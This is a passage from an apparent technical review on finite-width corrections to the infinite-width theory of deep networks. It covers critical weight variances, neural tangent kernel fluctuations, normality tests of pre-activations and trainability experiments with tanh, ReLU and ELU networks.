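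Tamai and colleagues also followed pairs of orthogonal inputs on the infinite-width critical line, at widths from 50 to 400, and averaged the results over 10,000 networks. The average of ε = 1 − c, where c is the correlation, fell faster than the infinite-width theory predicts. They described the decay by adding one term to the equation given earlier:

ε_{ℓ+1} = ε_ℓ − κ ε_ℓ² − (μ/n) ε_ℓ.

A fit gave μ ≈ 0.66. The new term changes the decay from one like 1/(κℓ) to an exponential one after roughly n/μ layers, or about 150 layers at width 100. They left the calculation of μ open because the finite-width recursion for the variances and covariances also involves higher moments.

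### The distance between two inputs as a random walk

Caesar approached the problem through the logarithm of the distance. For two nearby inputs, let d_ℓ² be the variance of the difference between a neuron's two pre-activations in layer ℓ of one network, given the layer below. The next value is

d_{ℓ+1}² = d_ℓ² · σ_w² (1/n) Σ_j φ′(z_j)² η_j², *(small distances, any width)*

where η_j is the difference at neuron j, rescaled to variance 1. As described earlier, the factor after d_ℓ² is χ₁ at infinite width but random at finite width. The logarithm of the squared distance is therefore a sum of random steps, or a random walk.

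Caesar gives an example that shows why the logarithm matters. Suppose each layer multiplies the squared distance by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The mean factor is 1, so the average squared distance over many networks stays constant. But most networks get roughly equal numbers of the two factors, and 1.1 × 0.9 is 0.99. In a typical network, the squared distance therefore falls by 1 percent every two layers and reaches about 37 percent of its starting value after 200 layers. The average stays constant because a few networks get unusually many factors of 1.1.

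Raising both factors by half a percent would keep the typical value constant. The average would then grow by half a percent per layer, to 2.7 times its starting value after 200 layers. So the typical network and the average over networks have different critical points.

The mean step of the walk, called its drift, shows where a typical network is critical. Caesar found that after the first few layers the drift is

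ln χ₁ + a₁/n,

up to smaller terms, where a₁ is a negative number that depends on φ and q*. Its main part comes from the curvature of the logarithm. Write the average over neurons as its mean times 1 + ε, where ε now stands for a small random error with mean zero. Then ln(1 + ε) has a mean of about −½ Var(ε), and

Var(ε) = (1/n) (3 E[φ′(z)⁴] / E[φ′(z)²]² − 1).

The mean of φ′⁴ is never smaller than the square of the mean of φ′², so Var(ε) is at least 2/n. For tanh with σ_b² = 0.05 on the infinite-width critical line, the Gaussian mean of φ′⁴ is 0.433 and that of φ′² is 0.568. This gives Var(ε) ≈ 3.0/n, which contributes −1.5 to a₁. Fluctuations in the conditional variance Q and a random correlation between the difference and the pre-activation bring the total to −1.68.

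The walk's variance grows by b₁/n per layer. The table compares three networks and includes the critical weight variance at width 64, calculated to first order in 1/n.

| Network | a₁ | b₁ | Critical σ_w², infinite width | Critical σ_w², typical network at n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no biases | −1 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| ReLU, no biases | −2.5 | 5 | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| Tanh, σ_b² = 0.05 | −1.68 | 3.99 | 1.76 | 1.88 |

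For tanh, the shift in σ_w² is about 7.9/n. This is larger than expected from a₁ alone because increasing σ_w² partly cancels its own effect on χ₁. Larger weights amplify differences, but they also raise q* and push more neurons into the flat parts of tanh. Increasing σ_w² by 0.1 therefore raises ln χ₁ by only about 0.02.

### What the shift means for one network

The shift of 7.9/n is only 0.008 at width 1000, compared with a weight variance of 1.76, but the drift acts in every layer. A typical tanh network of width 64 on the infinite-width critical line shrinks small squared distances by a factor of about 14 over 100 layers.

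Squared gradients shrink at the same rate, because they follow the same random walk. Caesar checked this by drawing explicit weight matrices for tanh networks of width 64 with σ_b² = 0.05 and backpropagating random gradients. The median squared gradient 96 layers below the output was 0.08 times its value at the output on the infinite-width line, and 0.83 times on the corrected line.

On the infinite-width line, the squared gradient averaged 1.6 times its value at the output, but the median ratio was one twentieth of that. The ratio was below 0.015 in a quarter of the networks and above 0.43 in another quarter. Calculating the mean would therefore suggest that gradients grow slightly, although they shrink in most networks. Gradients of an ordinary classification loss on images of handwritten digits followed the same walk within measurement error.

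A trained network processes many inputs, so Caesar also sent 200 pairs of nearby inputs through each of 1000 networks with 200 layers. The distance shrank for 93 percent of the pairs. About 40 percent of the variance in the logarithm of the distance was common to all pairs in a network, and the rest was specific to the pair. A favourable random initialization can therefore partly offset the drift for all inputs at once.

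### How the calculations and simulations fit together

The growth rate that Tamai and colleagues measured over 100,000 layers describes a typical network, while perturbative calculations such as Grosvenor and Jefferson's describe averages over networks. Caesar argues that this difference explains most of the disagreement.

If the logarithm of the squared distance is roughly Gaussian, the average squared distance grows at the rate (a₁ + ½b₁)/n per layer on the infinite-width line. This rate is zero for linear and ReLU networks, which agrees with the earlier symmetry argument that σ_w² = 2 is exactly critical for averages over ReLU networks. For tanh it is about +0.32/n, because large growth factors come in runs. When Q is small, more neurons lie in the steep part of tanh, and Q tends to stay small for several layers. The average distance therefore becomes critical at a slightly smaller weight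 variance than in the infinite-width theory, while the typical distance becomes critical at a larger one.

Even the shift of the average is hard to see in the power series. At fixed depth ℓ, a growth factor e^(rℓ/n) with constant r expands to 1 + rℓ/n plus smaller terms, so a critical point that has moved by order 1/n looks like an ordinary correction of order ℓ/n. The shift can be told apart from such a correction only when the depth is comparable to the width, and then all terms of the series matter.

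The fitted constant μ does not equal −a₁, because it describes the average of 1 − c for inputs that start far apart. This average falls even though the average of a small distance grows. The mean of ε − κε² is the mean of ε minus κ times the mean of ε², and the mean of ε² is larger than the square of the mean of ε whenever ε varies between networks. Random variation therefore makes large distances shrink more.

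An experiment cited by Grosvenor and Jefferson does not fit this account. At width 784 with σ_b² = 0.05, the transition appeared to lie at σ_w² ≈ 1.55 instead of the predicted 1.76. Caesar's formula gives an upward shift of 0.01 at this width. The observed shift is downward and about twenty times as large, so it probably has another cause.

### Orthogonal weights

An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length. Some initialization schemes use orthogonal matrices scaled by σ_w instead of independent random weights. Caesar used these scaled matrices to test the explanation of the shift.

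In a linear network, a Gaussian weight matrix stretches each vector by a slightly different factor, which produces the whole random walk. Orthogonal matrices stretch every vector equally, so the walk and the shift disappear. In a tanh network with orthogonal weights, some randomness remains because the slopes φ′(z_j) still vary from neuron to neuron. For σ_b² = 0.05, the theory gives a₁ = −0.51 with orthogonal weights, compared with −1.68 with Gaussian weights.

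In simulations the shift was about a quarter as large as with Gaussian weights. The infinite-width critical line is the same for both kinds of matrix, so this difference supports the idea that fluctuations cause the shift. However, the measured drift and shift were 13 to 18 percent smaller than predicted, and Caesar did not find the reason.

### Where the expansion fails

The formula for the shift comes from one single-author paper, published in November 2026. Its special cases for linear and ReLU networks match earlier results for a single input. For tanh, Caesar compared the predicted drift with simulations that draw each layer's pre-activations from their exact conditional Gaussian distribution. The two agreed to within 2 percent along most of the critical line at widths 64 and 256. The formula underestimated the shift of the line by 13 percent at width 64, but matched it within the statistical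 error at widths of 256 and above.

The expansion requires Q to settle in far fewer than n layers. It therefore fails in narrow networks near the zero-bias end of the tanh line (σ_w² = 1), where Q settles slowly. For example, at q* = 0.02 and width 16, the predicted drift is −1.02/n and the measured drift is −0.64/n.

The shift is also much larger there. Without biases, the growth of q* cancels the first-order effect of larger weights, so ln χ₁ is only about (σ_w² − 1)²/3. Since a₁ is close to −1 at this end, the drift vanishes when σ_w² − 1 is roughly √(3/n), which makes the shift of order 1/√n instead of 1/n. With higher-order terms in σ_w² − 1 included, the critical weight variance is 1.31 at width 64 and 1.13 at width 256.

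Non-Gaussian weights add another term to a₁. Caesar shows that this term is zero in linear networks but does not calculate it for tanh. In Caesar's training runs, correcting the line for finite width did not measurably change the final accuracy.

### How random the NTK is at initialization

A network with one hidden layer shows how the same fluctuations affect the NTK. Take ReLU with σ_w² = 2, no biases and an input whose first-layer variance is 1. The kernel between this input and itself is

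Θ_2(x, x) = (2/n) Σ_j (z_j² + ω_j²), *(exact at every width)*

where the sum covers only neurons with a positive pre-activation z_j, and ω_j is the output weight of neuron j. Its mean is 2 and its variance is 12/n. The standard deviation is therefore 17 percent of the mean at width 100 and 1.7 percent at width 10,000.

Deeper networks have more random kernels. Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied ReLU networks with σ_w² = 2 and biases that start at zero but change during training. They proved that the ratio

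E[Θ(x, x)²] / E[Θ(x, x)]²

grows like e^(5L/n), up to constant factors. Their proof allows any symmetric weight distribution that has a density and a finite fourth moment.

The exponent comes from the contribution of each layer's weights, which is the squared signal that reaches the layer from below times the squared gradient that reaches it from above. This product has about one random factor for each hidden layer, so its second moment grows like (1 + 5/n)^L, or about e^(5L/n), as the second moment of Q did in the kurtosis calculation. At L = n/10 this is 1.6, and at L = n it is 148.

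Hanin and Nica conclude that the kernel stays random if depth and width grow in proportion, however large both become. Their theorem does not specify the constant factors, so it proves this only when L/n is large enough. The calculation with individual factors indicates that the kernel also stays random at smaller ratios.

The earlier symmetry argument implied that the mean of Θ(x, x) in a ReLU network equals its infinite-width value at every width. An experiment that averages the kernel over many initializations could therefore agree perfectly with the theory even at a depth where the kernels of individual networks differ greatly.

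### How far the kernel moves during training

The NTK theory also requires the kernel to stay constant during training. Hanin and Nica calculated its mean change after one gradient step on a single example with the squared loss. Relative to the mean kernel, and divided by the learning rate, the change is of order

(L² / (n n_0)) e^(5L/n),

where n_0 is the number of input coordinates. At fixed depth this shrinks like 1/n, faster than the bound of order 1/√n in the proof of Jacot and colleagues. But it grows at least as fast as the square of the depth. At width 1000, going from 10 to 100 layers increases it by a factor of about 160, apart from the constants that the theorem leaves open.

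If L, n and n_0 all grow in proportion, one training step changes the kernel by an amount comparable to the kernel itself. Training could then adapt the kernel to the data, which cannot happen in the infinite-width theory. But Hanin and Nica note that training ReLU networks becomes numerically unstable unless L/n is fairly small. They conjecture that there is a useful range where L/n is small but not zero and the kernel adapts slightly to the data. Their theorem covers only the first step and a single input, so it does not show how the kernel adapts over a whole training run.

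### Corrections for other activation functions

In *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2026) extended the calculation of the kernel's statistics to general activation functions and several inputs. They expanded the statistics in powers of 1/n, as Roberts and Yaida did, but organized the terms with diagrams borrowed from particle physics. Each diagram stands for a product of Gaussian averages, and a correction is the sum of these products over every diagram allowed by a fixed set of rules.

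They used this method to derive a recursion for the first correction to the mean NTK. Two of its five terms carry forward the previous layer's corrections to the mean covariance and the mean NTK. The other three come from fluctuations in the pre-activations and from the way the pre-activations and the NTK fluctuate together. Fluctuations matter because the average of a curved function depends on how much its argument varies.

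Guillen and colleagues tested the recursion on four-layer networks with the activation function GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Its predictions closely matched the average NTK of 100,000 random networks at each width above about 20. They also extended the ReLU result that the mean of Θ(x, x) needs no correction to every activation function that satisfies φ(az) = aφ(z) for all positive a. However, the mean kernel between two different inputs does need a correction.

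They also proved that finite width does not move the critical point for the average statistics of the NTK, at any order in 1/n. In their simulations of ReLU networks of width 200, the average kernel grew linearly over 30 layers at σ_w² = 2, grew exponentially at larger values, and decayed exponentially at smaller ones. This is consistent with the shift for typical networks. The value of a₁ for ReLU gives a typical critical variance of 2.03 at width 200, and at σ_w² = 2 the typical squared gradient falls by only about a third over 30 layers, which an average over many networks would not show.

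### How kernel errors pass from layer to layer

Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026), in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, examined the zero-bias end of the critical line, where Caesar's expansion fails. For activation functions such as tanh and sine, the pre-activation variance there shrinks in proportion to 1/ℓ, and the network becomes nearly linear in its deeper layers. The correlation between two inputs therefore tends to a limit that depends on their initial correlation.

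They describe the difference between the covariances in one network and their infinite-width values. As in the earlier recursion for Var(Q), each layer passes on part of the difference and adds new noise. They trace this noise to two sources:

- The weight matrix stretches different vectors by different factors. The relative variance of this noise is of order 1/n in every layer.
- The nonlinearity averages over finitely many neurons. This noise fades with depth, because the network becomes more nearly linear as the pre-activations shrink.

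With Gaussian weights, the stretching dominates and the relative variance of the covariances grows like ℓ/n. With orthogonal weights, only the fading noise remains, and the relative variance does not grow with depth. Combette and colleagues derived these rates for a single input and assumed they also hold for two. In simulations of sine networks of width 512 with Gaussian weights, the correlations of individual pairs drifted randomly, while their average stayed close to the infinite-width prediction.

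These errors also enter the NTK, which is a sum over layers of covariances multiplied by inner products of gradients. Combette and colleagues proved that when the width goes to infinity before the depth, the NTK at this critical point becomes proportional to the limiting correlation between the inputs. The kernel of a very deep network therefore still takes different values for similar and dissimilar inputs, unlike the limit that Hayou and colleagues found elsewhere on the critical line.

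At finite width, random errors in the kernel change its eigenvalues. The number of training steps depends on the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, so errors that bring the smallest eigenvalue closer to zero slow training. Combette and colleagues therefore recommend orthogonal weights for deep networks. They do not develop a full finite-width theory of the NTK.

### Prediction errors with a frozen kernel

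Kernel fluctuations affect predictions even if the kernel does not change during training. In *Loop Corrections in Random Feature Models*, Kim (2026) considered networks in which only the last layer is trained, with a penalty on large output weights. The relevant kernel K for two inputs is the product of a last-hidden-layer neuron's outputs on them, averaged over the neurons in that layer.

For a single training example with target y, the squared training error is γ²y²/(K + γ)², where γ > 0 is the strength of the penalty. If K has mean K̄, expanding around this mean gives an average error of

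(γ²y²/(K̄ + γ)²) · (1 + 3 Var(K)/(K̄ + γ)²),

up to smaller terms. Using the correct mean kernel therefore underestimates the average training error by a relative amount of order 1/n.

For test inputs, Kim showed that the correction also depends on how the kernel between test and training inputs covaries with the kernel among the training inputs. In Kim's experiments, omitting this covariance made the predicted test error wrong, although the predicted training error remained accurate. The approximation itself broke down when the penalty γ was too small for the width, because a small γ amplifies fluctuations in the kernel's smallest eigenvalues.

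## Simulations of untrained networks

Most of the finite-width formulas are expansions, and the exact ones cover only special cases. A simulation needs no expansion because it samples the parameters of an actual network, runs the network and records its pre-activations.

### One neuron in thousands of networks

The direct test of the Gaussian hypothesis is to fix one input and one neuron, redraw the parameters several thousand times, and compare the distribution of the neuron's pre-activations with a Gaussian.

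Each network should contribute only one value. All the neurons in a layer share the same conditional variance Q, so a histogram of one wide layer looks Gaussian whatever Q is, and doesn't show how Q varies between networks. The SIREN histograms of Sitzmann and colleagues have this limitation because they came from a single network.

The direct method takes a lot of computation because a network with 100 layers of width 1000 has about 100 million weights, and every repetition requires drawing all of them again. When the weights are Gaussian and there is only one input, a program can instead compute Q from the current layer and draw the next layer's pre-activations directly from a Gaussian with variance Q. Caesar used this shortcut, which takes a thousand random numbers per layer instead of a million.

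### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic measures how far a set of recorded values is from a given distribution. Let F_s(z) be the fraction of the s recorded values that are at most z, and let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is at most z. The statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

D = max over z of |F_s(z) − Φ(z)|.

Even exactly Gaussian values give a positive D, because the distribution of a finite sample never matches the Gaussian perfectly. For large s, D exceeds 1.36/√s in 5 percent of such samples. The usual test therefore rejects the Gaussian distribution when D exceeds this threshold, which is 0.0136 for 10,000 draws.

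### One image through 100 layers

Wolinski and Arbel applied the test to an image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. They passed the image through fully connected networks with 100 layers of width 10, 100 or 1000, and drew the parameters 10,000 times for each width. The weights were Gaussian, with variances on the Edge of Chaos. Before each comparison they subtracted the mean of the recorded values and divided by their standard deviation, so that only the shape of the distribution mattered.

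The test rejected the Gaussian distribution for ReLU at all three widths, but for tanh only at width 10, which seemed to conflict with the limit theorems. Wolinski and Arbel concluded that the Gaussian hypothesis mostly fails for ReLU in several practical cases but holds for tanh at reasonable widths. Their paper first appeared as a preprint in 2022. In the abstract of the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, they still describe the hypothesis as challenged by theory and experiment at finite width.

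Using a single image is not a serious weakness, because with Gaussian weights the distribution of a pre-activation depends on the image only through its length. In a ReLU network without biases, changing the length only rescales the pre-activations, so all images give the same distribution after standardization. Wolinski and Arbel compared images from different classes at width 100 and found that, with each image normalized individually, the distance from a Gaussian changed across layers in nearly the same way for all of them.

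### Why ReLU fails and tanh passes

The excess kurtosis calculated earlier explains this pattern. The following estimate is not part of Wolinski and Arbel's paper. Integrating the para-Gaussian density shows that a small excess kurtosis κ₄ changes the probability of a value below x by

−(κ₄/24)(x³ − 3x) · (Gaussian density at x).

This change is largest at 0.74 standard deviations from the centre, where its size is about 0.023 κ₄. A test with 10,000 draws should therefore reject a Gaussian distribution once κ₄ is near 0.6. By the ReLU formula, a network of width 1000 reaches that value after about 36 layers.

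| Network | Excess kurtosis | Estimated start of rejection | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, width 10 | 1.5 in layer 2, then growing | Layer 2 | Rejected |
| ReLU, width 100 | 0.65 in layer 5, then growing | Layer 5 | Rejected |
| ReLU, width 1000 | 0.6 near layer 37, then growing | About layer 37 | Rejected |
| Tanh, width 10 | Levels off near 0.5 | Borderline | Rejected |
| Tanh, width 100 | Levels off near 0.05 | Never | Not rejected |
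| Tanh, width 1000 | Levels off near 0.005 | Never | Not rejected |

The estimates agree with all the results except in the borderline case of tanh at width 10, where a first-order formula is unreliable. By the same estimates, the test would usually not reject the Gaussian hypothesis for a ReLU network of width 1000 with 10 or 20 layers, so the rejection at 100 layers is due to the depth as much as to the activation function.

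The layer numbers are also approximate because the threshold of 0.0136 assumes that the mean and variance of the Gaussian are fixed in advance. Standardizing the sample fits the Gaussian to the data and makes D smaller, so the correct 5 percent threshold is about 0.009. With that threshold, the test would start rejecting at width 1000 after about 25 layers. Tanh at width 100 would still pass, because its excess kurtosis adds only about 0.001 to D.

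In a ReLU network of width 10 with zero biases, all ten neurons of a layer have negative pre-activations with probability 1/1024. ReLU then sets the whole layer to zero, which makes every later pre-activation zero too. By layer 100 this has happened in about 9 percent of networks. A Gaussian with positive variance gives any single value probability zero, so the resulting jump in the distribution function at zero is enough to make D at least 0.045, more than three times the threshold.

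### Dependence between neurons

In a separate experiment, Wolinski and Arbel examined how dependence between hidden neurons affects the next layer. They used networks with one hidden layer and randomly drew both the inputs and the weights 200,000 times for each setting.

With a single random input coordinate, the output was far from Gaussian for every activation function, at hidden widths up to 10. This input acts like a one-neuron bottleneck, whereas the Gaussian hypothesis keeps the input fixed. When the input and the hidden layer had the same width, the output came closer to Gaussian as that width increased.

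In this equal-width setting, tanh networks with weights of 1 or −1 had the pre-activations closest to Gaussian at the larger widths. Wolinski and Arbel found this puzzling, since such weights make the output exactly zero half the time in a simple linear example. The result is probably due to the lower excess kurtosis of two-valued weights in the earlier calculation.

The published abstract is more precise about dependence than the preprint's, stating that the activation functions designed to keep pre-activations Gaussian do so under the assumption that the pre-activations are independent.

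### Correlations between images

The correlation map can also be compared with simulations. Wolinski and Arbel randomly initialized each architecture 1000 times and passed the same 100 CIFAR-10 images, ten from each class, through each resulting network. After 10, 30 and 50 layers, they estimated the correlation between the pre-activations of every pair of images, then averaged the results by class.

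On the Edge of Chaos, the infinite-width theory predicts that every correlation tends to 1. The average correlations did so for tanh at both widths reported, 10 and 100, and for ReLU at width 100. At width 100, they converged much faster for ReLU than for tanh, as the two correlation maps predict.

With ReLU at width 10, however, some correlations between classes were lower after 30 layers than after 10, and it was unclear whether they converged. In a similar run with handwritten digits, most correlations approached 1, but those involving the digit 2 settled near 0.7.

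Increasing the width from 10 to 100 neurons per layer slowed the convergence for tanh but sped it up for ReLU. Wolinski and Arbel called this a striking inconsistency with the Edge of Chaos theory and attributed it to the infinite-width approximation, which removes the width from the equations. They did not explain why the two effects are opposite, but the finite-width calculations may explain this.

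For tanh, the result matches the extra term that Tamai and colleagues added to the equation for 1 − c. That term makes the average of 1 − c shrink faster in narrow networks. With their fitted value μ = 0.66, the tanh value κ = 0.07 and a starting correlation of 0.5, the equation gives a correlation after 50 layers of 0.99 at width 10 and 0.86 at width 100. These numbers are only indicative, because the fit used widths of 50 and above.

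For ReLU, the likely cause is that narrow networks stretch different inputs by different amounts. With depth, the pre-activations for two images become proportional in each network. Because ReLU preserves scale, their ratio then stays fixed through later layers, but it varies from one network to the next. Suppose the pre-activation for image A is twice that for image B in half of all networks and half of it in the rest, and the smaller of the two always has variance 1. The mean product is then 2 and both variances are 2.5, so the correlation across networks is 2/2.5 = 0.8, even though the two values are exactly proportional in every network.

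If the correlation is computed over the random draws, as the definition of c implies, its limit in a finite-width ReLU network is below 1. The ratio varies less in a wider network, so the limit is closer to 1, which looks like faster convergence. Tanh networks with biases do not have this problem, because the variance map pulls both variances toward the same q*.

Sampling error probably adds to the irregularities at width 10. For ReLU, the kurtosis formula gives an excess kurtosis of about a billion by layer 50, so a few extreme networks dominate any average over 1000 draws. The value of 0.7 for one digit may therefore be weak evidence about that digit.

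### Densities from millions of draws

Nica and Ortmann estimated the whole density of a pre-activation in ReLU networks of width 100. They drew about 16.8 million samples for each of three depths, with 2, 4 and 8 hidden layers below the neuron, and sorted the values into bins 0.1 wide. If p_k is the fraction of samples in bin k and q_k is the probability that an approximation gives to that bin, the binned total variation distance is

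½ Σ_k |p_k − q_k|.

The simulated densities moved further from the Gaussian as depth increased, and the para-Gaussian law matched them better than the Gaussian did. If Q is approximately log-normal with the variance given by the exact formula, the total variation distance from the Gaussian is roughly 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06 at the three depths. After eight hidden layers, the Gaussian approximation can therefore put the probability of an event off by about six percentage points.

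The large sample was necessary because random variation in the bin counts produces a positive distance even when the approximation is exact. With 10,000 draws, this error would average about 0.03, as large as the effect after four hidden layers. With 16.8 million draws, it is about 0.0007.

Other simulations by Nica and Ortmann examined the parts of the Gaussian hypothesis that a test of one neuron on one input leaves out. In ReLU networks of width 64 with four hidden layers below, they recorded two neurons responding to the same input. The hypothesis predicts that the joint density of the two values, x and y, is the product of their separate densities. When both are in units of standard deviations, the para-Gaussian law multiplies this product by approximately

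1 + (κ/4)(x² − 1)(y² − 1), where κ = Var(Q)/E[Q]² = 0.35.

The two neurons' values are 9 percent more likely to both be near zero than if the neurons were independent, and 79 percent more likely to both be near two standard deviations. It is 26 percent less likely that one value is near zero and the other near two standard deviations. In about two million simulated pairs, the neurons were uncorrelated but dependent.

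In simulations, Nica and Ortmann found that a first-order recursion, which corrects the Gaussian prediction, was accurate while depth was small compared with width but gave values that were too low once the two were comparable. With 32 hidden layers of width 64, the exact covariance between the squares of two ReLU neurons is 10.1, while the recursion gives 2.5 and the Gaussian hypothesis gives 0.

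The para-Gaussian law was also tested on the joint density of one neuron's pre-activations at two inputs, in a linear network with four hidden layers of width 32 below the neuron. It closely matched about four million samples in the central region. It overestimated the density in the tails because its polynomial correction to the Gaussian keeps growing, while the ratio of the true density to the Gaussian does not grow in the same way.

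### Early comparisons with Gaussian processes

Matthews and colleagues compared finite random networks with their limiting Gaussian processes in 2018, before explicit convergence rates for deep networks were available. They used the maximum mean discrepancy, the largest difference between a function's averages under two distributions, over a chosen class of smooth functions. Unlike the usual Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, it can compare the outputs at several inputs at once.

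They also compared the predictions of finite networks and the Gaussian process after conditioning on data. They sampled from the networks' Bayesian posterior, the distribution of the parameters given the training examples, and calculated the Gaussian process posterior exactly. The predictions agreed closely on five of six datasets. Sampling took so much computation that they could compare only small networks and datasets.

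This result is about predictions, so it is only indirect evidence about the distribution of the pre-activations. Two models can make similar predictions on a dataset even if their distributions differ in ways the data do not reveal. Matthews and colleagues concluded from this result that researchers who study Bayesian neural networks should routinely compare them with the corresponding Gaussian process.

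### The limits of the tests

Whether the test rejects Gaussianity depends on the number of draws as well as on the network. In a tanh network of width 100, the pre-activations are never exactly Gaussian from the second layer on, and about 1.3 million draws should be enough for the test to reject. Wolinski and Arbel saw the same effect in a one-layer experiment with ten million draws. The test rejected Gaussianity even for the activation functions they had designed to produce Gaussian pre-activations, although all of these would have passed with 18,000 draws.

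A pass is equally hard to interpret. Wolinski and Arbel point out that failing to reject the Gaussian distribution does not establish it, because the sample may be too small or the test unsuitable. They say a positive conclusion would require a test whose null hypothesis is that the distribution is not Gaussian, or at least a calculation of how often their test detects departures from a Gaussian. The statistic D is more useful than the pass-or-fail result because, up to sampling error, it bounds the Gaussian approximation's error in the probability that a pre-activation falls below any given threshold.

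With Gaussian weights, recording Q instead of the pre-activation gives a more sensitive test of Gaussianity. By the kurtosis formula, the pre-activation is not Gaussian if Q varies at all. In the tanh network of width 100, Q varies by about 13 percent between networks. This variation is easy to measure with ten thousand draws, whereas a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the same number of pre-activations does not detect any departure from a Gaussian.

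The statistic is also weak in the tails, where both curves are close to 0 or 1 and cannot differ by much. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer of width 100, a value more than four standard deviations above the mean is more than twice as likely as under a Gaussian, but the two probabilities differ by only about 4 in 100,000. The test would need about a billion draws to detect this difference from that part of the distribution alone.

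Testing one neuron on one input also does not check the hypothesis's claims about joint distributions. For example, with the earlier activation function that takes only the values 1 and −1, the pre-activations for two inputs are generally not jointly Gaussian, but this test would have no deviation to detect.

The same gap affects the favourable result for tanh, because the difference between the pre-activations for two nearby inputs can be much further from Gaussian than either one alone. In a tanh network with σ_b² = 0.05, Caesar's random walk adds about 4/n to the variance of the logarithm of the squared distance in each layer. After 50 layers of width 100, that variance is about 2, which corresponds to an excess kurtosis of roughly 20 for the difference, compared with less than 0.1 for each pre-activation on its own. With ten thousand draws, a normality test would therefore decisively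 reject a Gaussian distribution for the difference but would not reject one for a single pre-activation in the same network.

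## Training experiments

Normality tests measure how far an untrained network's pre-activations are from Gaussian, but not how much that distance affects training. To study this effect, some researchers trained networks with many different initial variances and checked whether the Gaussian formulas correctly predicted which ones would learn. Others redesigned the network to keep its pre-activations close to Gaussian and checked whether it learned better.

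### The trainable depth of tanh networks

Schoenholz and colleagues predicted that ξ_c, the depth scale of the correlation, limits how deep a network can be and still be trainable. To test this, they trained tanh networks with 10 to 300 layers, a bias variance of 0.05 and weight variances from 1 to 4.

The networks learned when they had fewer than about 6ξ_c layers. Over that depth, the correlation's distance from its limit shrinks by a factor of e⁶, or about 400. The same rule fitted the results on MNIST and CIFAR-10, for runs of 200 to 14,000 steps, and with both stochastic gradient descent and RMSProp, which adapts the step size for each parameter. For the ordered tanh network in the earlier table, where ξ_c is 5, the rule gives a limit of about 30 layers. *Towards quantifying information flows* (2021) repeats the test in a cruder form, and the trainable depth also decreases on both sides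 of the predicted critical value, σ_w² ≈ 1.76.

Schoenholz and colleagues took the factor of 6 from their results and had no explanation for it. The theory therefore predicts how the trainable depth varies with the weight and bias variances, but not its actual value.

In the ordered phase, ξ_c is also the depth scale over which gradients vanish, so either the loss of correlation or the loss of gradient could set the limit. Schoenholz and colleagues separated the two with dropout, a training method that sets randomly chosen neurons to zero, with a new choice for every example. Let ρ be the probability that a neuron stays active. For a single input, dropout only raises the effective weight variance to σ_w²/ρ, so a suitable σ_w² still keeps the gradients at a constant size. But two copies of the same image now pass through different sets of neurons. If their correlation is 1 in one layer, in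 the next it is

1 − ((1−ρ)/ρ) σ_w² E[φ(√q* g)²] / q*. *(Gaussian hypothesis)*

Because this is below 1, the correlation has no critical point, and ξ_c stays finite for every weight variance. Dropping 1 percent of the neurons reduced the trainable depth to about 100 layers. The formula for ξ_c also predicted the trainable region at dropout rates of 2 and 6 percent.

This is good evidence that stable gradient sizes are not enough for training. But the covariance between the gradients of two examples decays over the same depth scale ξ_c, so the evidence does not show that the correlation between pre-activations is what matters. A network may fail to train because its deep layers do not distinguish between images, or because different images give unrelated gradients for its early weights.

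*The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2021) objects that this line of research explains trainability by "signal propagation" without defining the term. The objection has merit. The tanh function and almost every square random matrix are invertible, so with unlimited numerical precision one could recover the input image from any layer of a constant-width tanh network in either phase. In the ordered phase, the differences between images become very small but do not disappear. The measured link between ξ_c and trainability does not depend on a definition of signal propagation, but it remains empirical.

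These experiments test the Gaussian hypothesis only coarsely. In a tanh network of width 100, the excess kurtosis of a pre-activation is about 0.05, which is too small to visibly move the boundary on a map covering weight variances from 1 to 4. A large departure from a Gaussian would have moved it visibly, because χ₁ for tanh depends on the shape of the distribution.

### The same test with ReLU and ELU

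Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019), in *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training*, extended the comparison to other activation functions. One was ELU, a smoother relative of ReLU that equals x for positive x and eˣ − 1 for negative x. They trained networks with 200 layers of width 300 for 100 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. They started from the Edge of Chaos or from an ordered network with σ_w² = σ_b² = 1. The test accuracies were as follows, where 10 percent corresponds to guessing:

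| Activation function | MNIST, Edge of Chaos | MNIST, ordered phase | CIFAR-10, Edge of Chaos | CIFAR-10, ordered phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 93.6% | 10.1% | 36.6% | 9.9% |
| ELU | 97.6% | 10.1% | 46–48% | 10.1% |
| tanh | 97.2% | 10.0% | 44.1% | 9.8% |

(The paper has two different values for ELU on CIFAR-10.)

The ordered networks were again far from the boundary. For ReLU with σ_w² = 1, χ₁ is 1/2 and ξ_c is 1.4 layers, so the maximum trainable depth would be about nine layers under the rule of Schoenholz and colleagues. The table does not include the chaotic phase.

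The network in the ReLU row trained at the predicted setting even though the pre-activations in its last layers are far from Gaussian, with an excess kurtosis of nearly 80 by the earlier formula. The prediction still worked because σ_w² = 2 follows from symmetry and does not require Gaussian pre-activations. Successful training at a predicted variance is therefore not evidence for the Gaussian hypothesis when the activation function is ReLU.

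The ReLU network also learned more slowly, reaching 67 percent accuracy on MNIST after ten epochs, compared with 90 percent for tanh and 96 percent for ELU. Hayou and colleagues attribute this to correlations converging to 1 faster in ReLU networks on the Edge of Chaos. This is plausible, but a ReLU network of this shape also has much larger random fluctuations than a tanh network, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

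Hayou and colleagues also added batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's values over a batch of examples to a standard mean and variance. MNIST accuracy fell slightly for ReLU, to 93.1 percent, but dropped to 10.7 percent for tanh. They suggest that training changes the normalization's parameters from the first step, after which the Edge of Chaos calculation for gradients no longer applies.

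### Where on the Edge of Chaos to start

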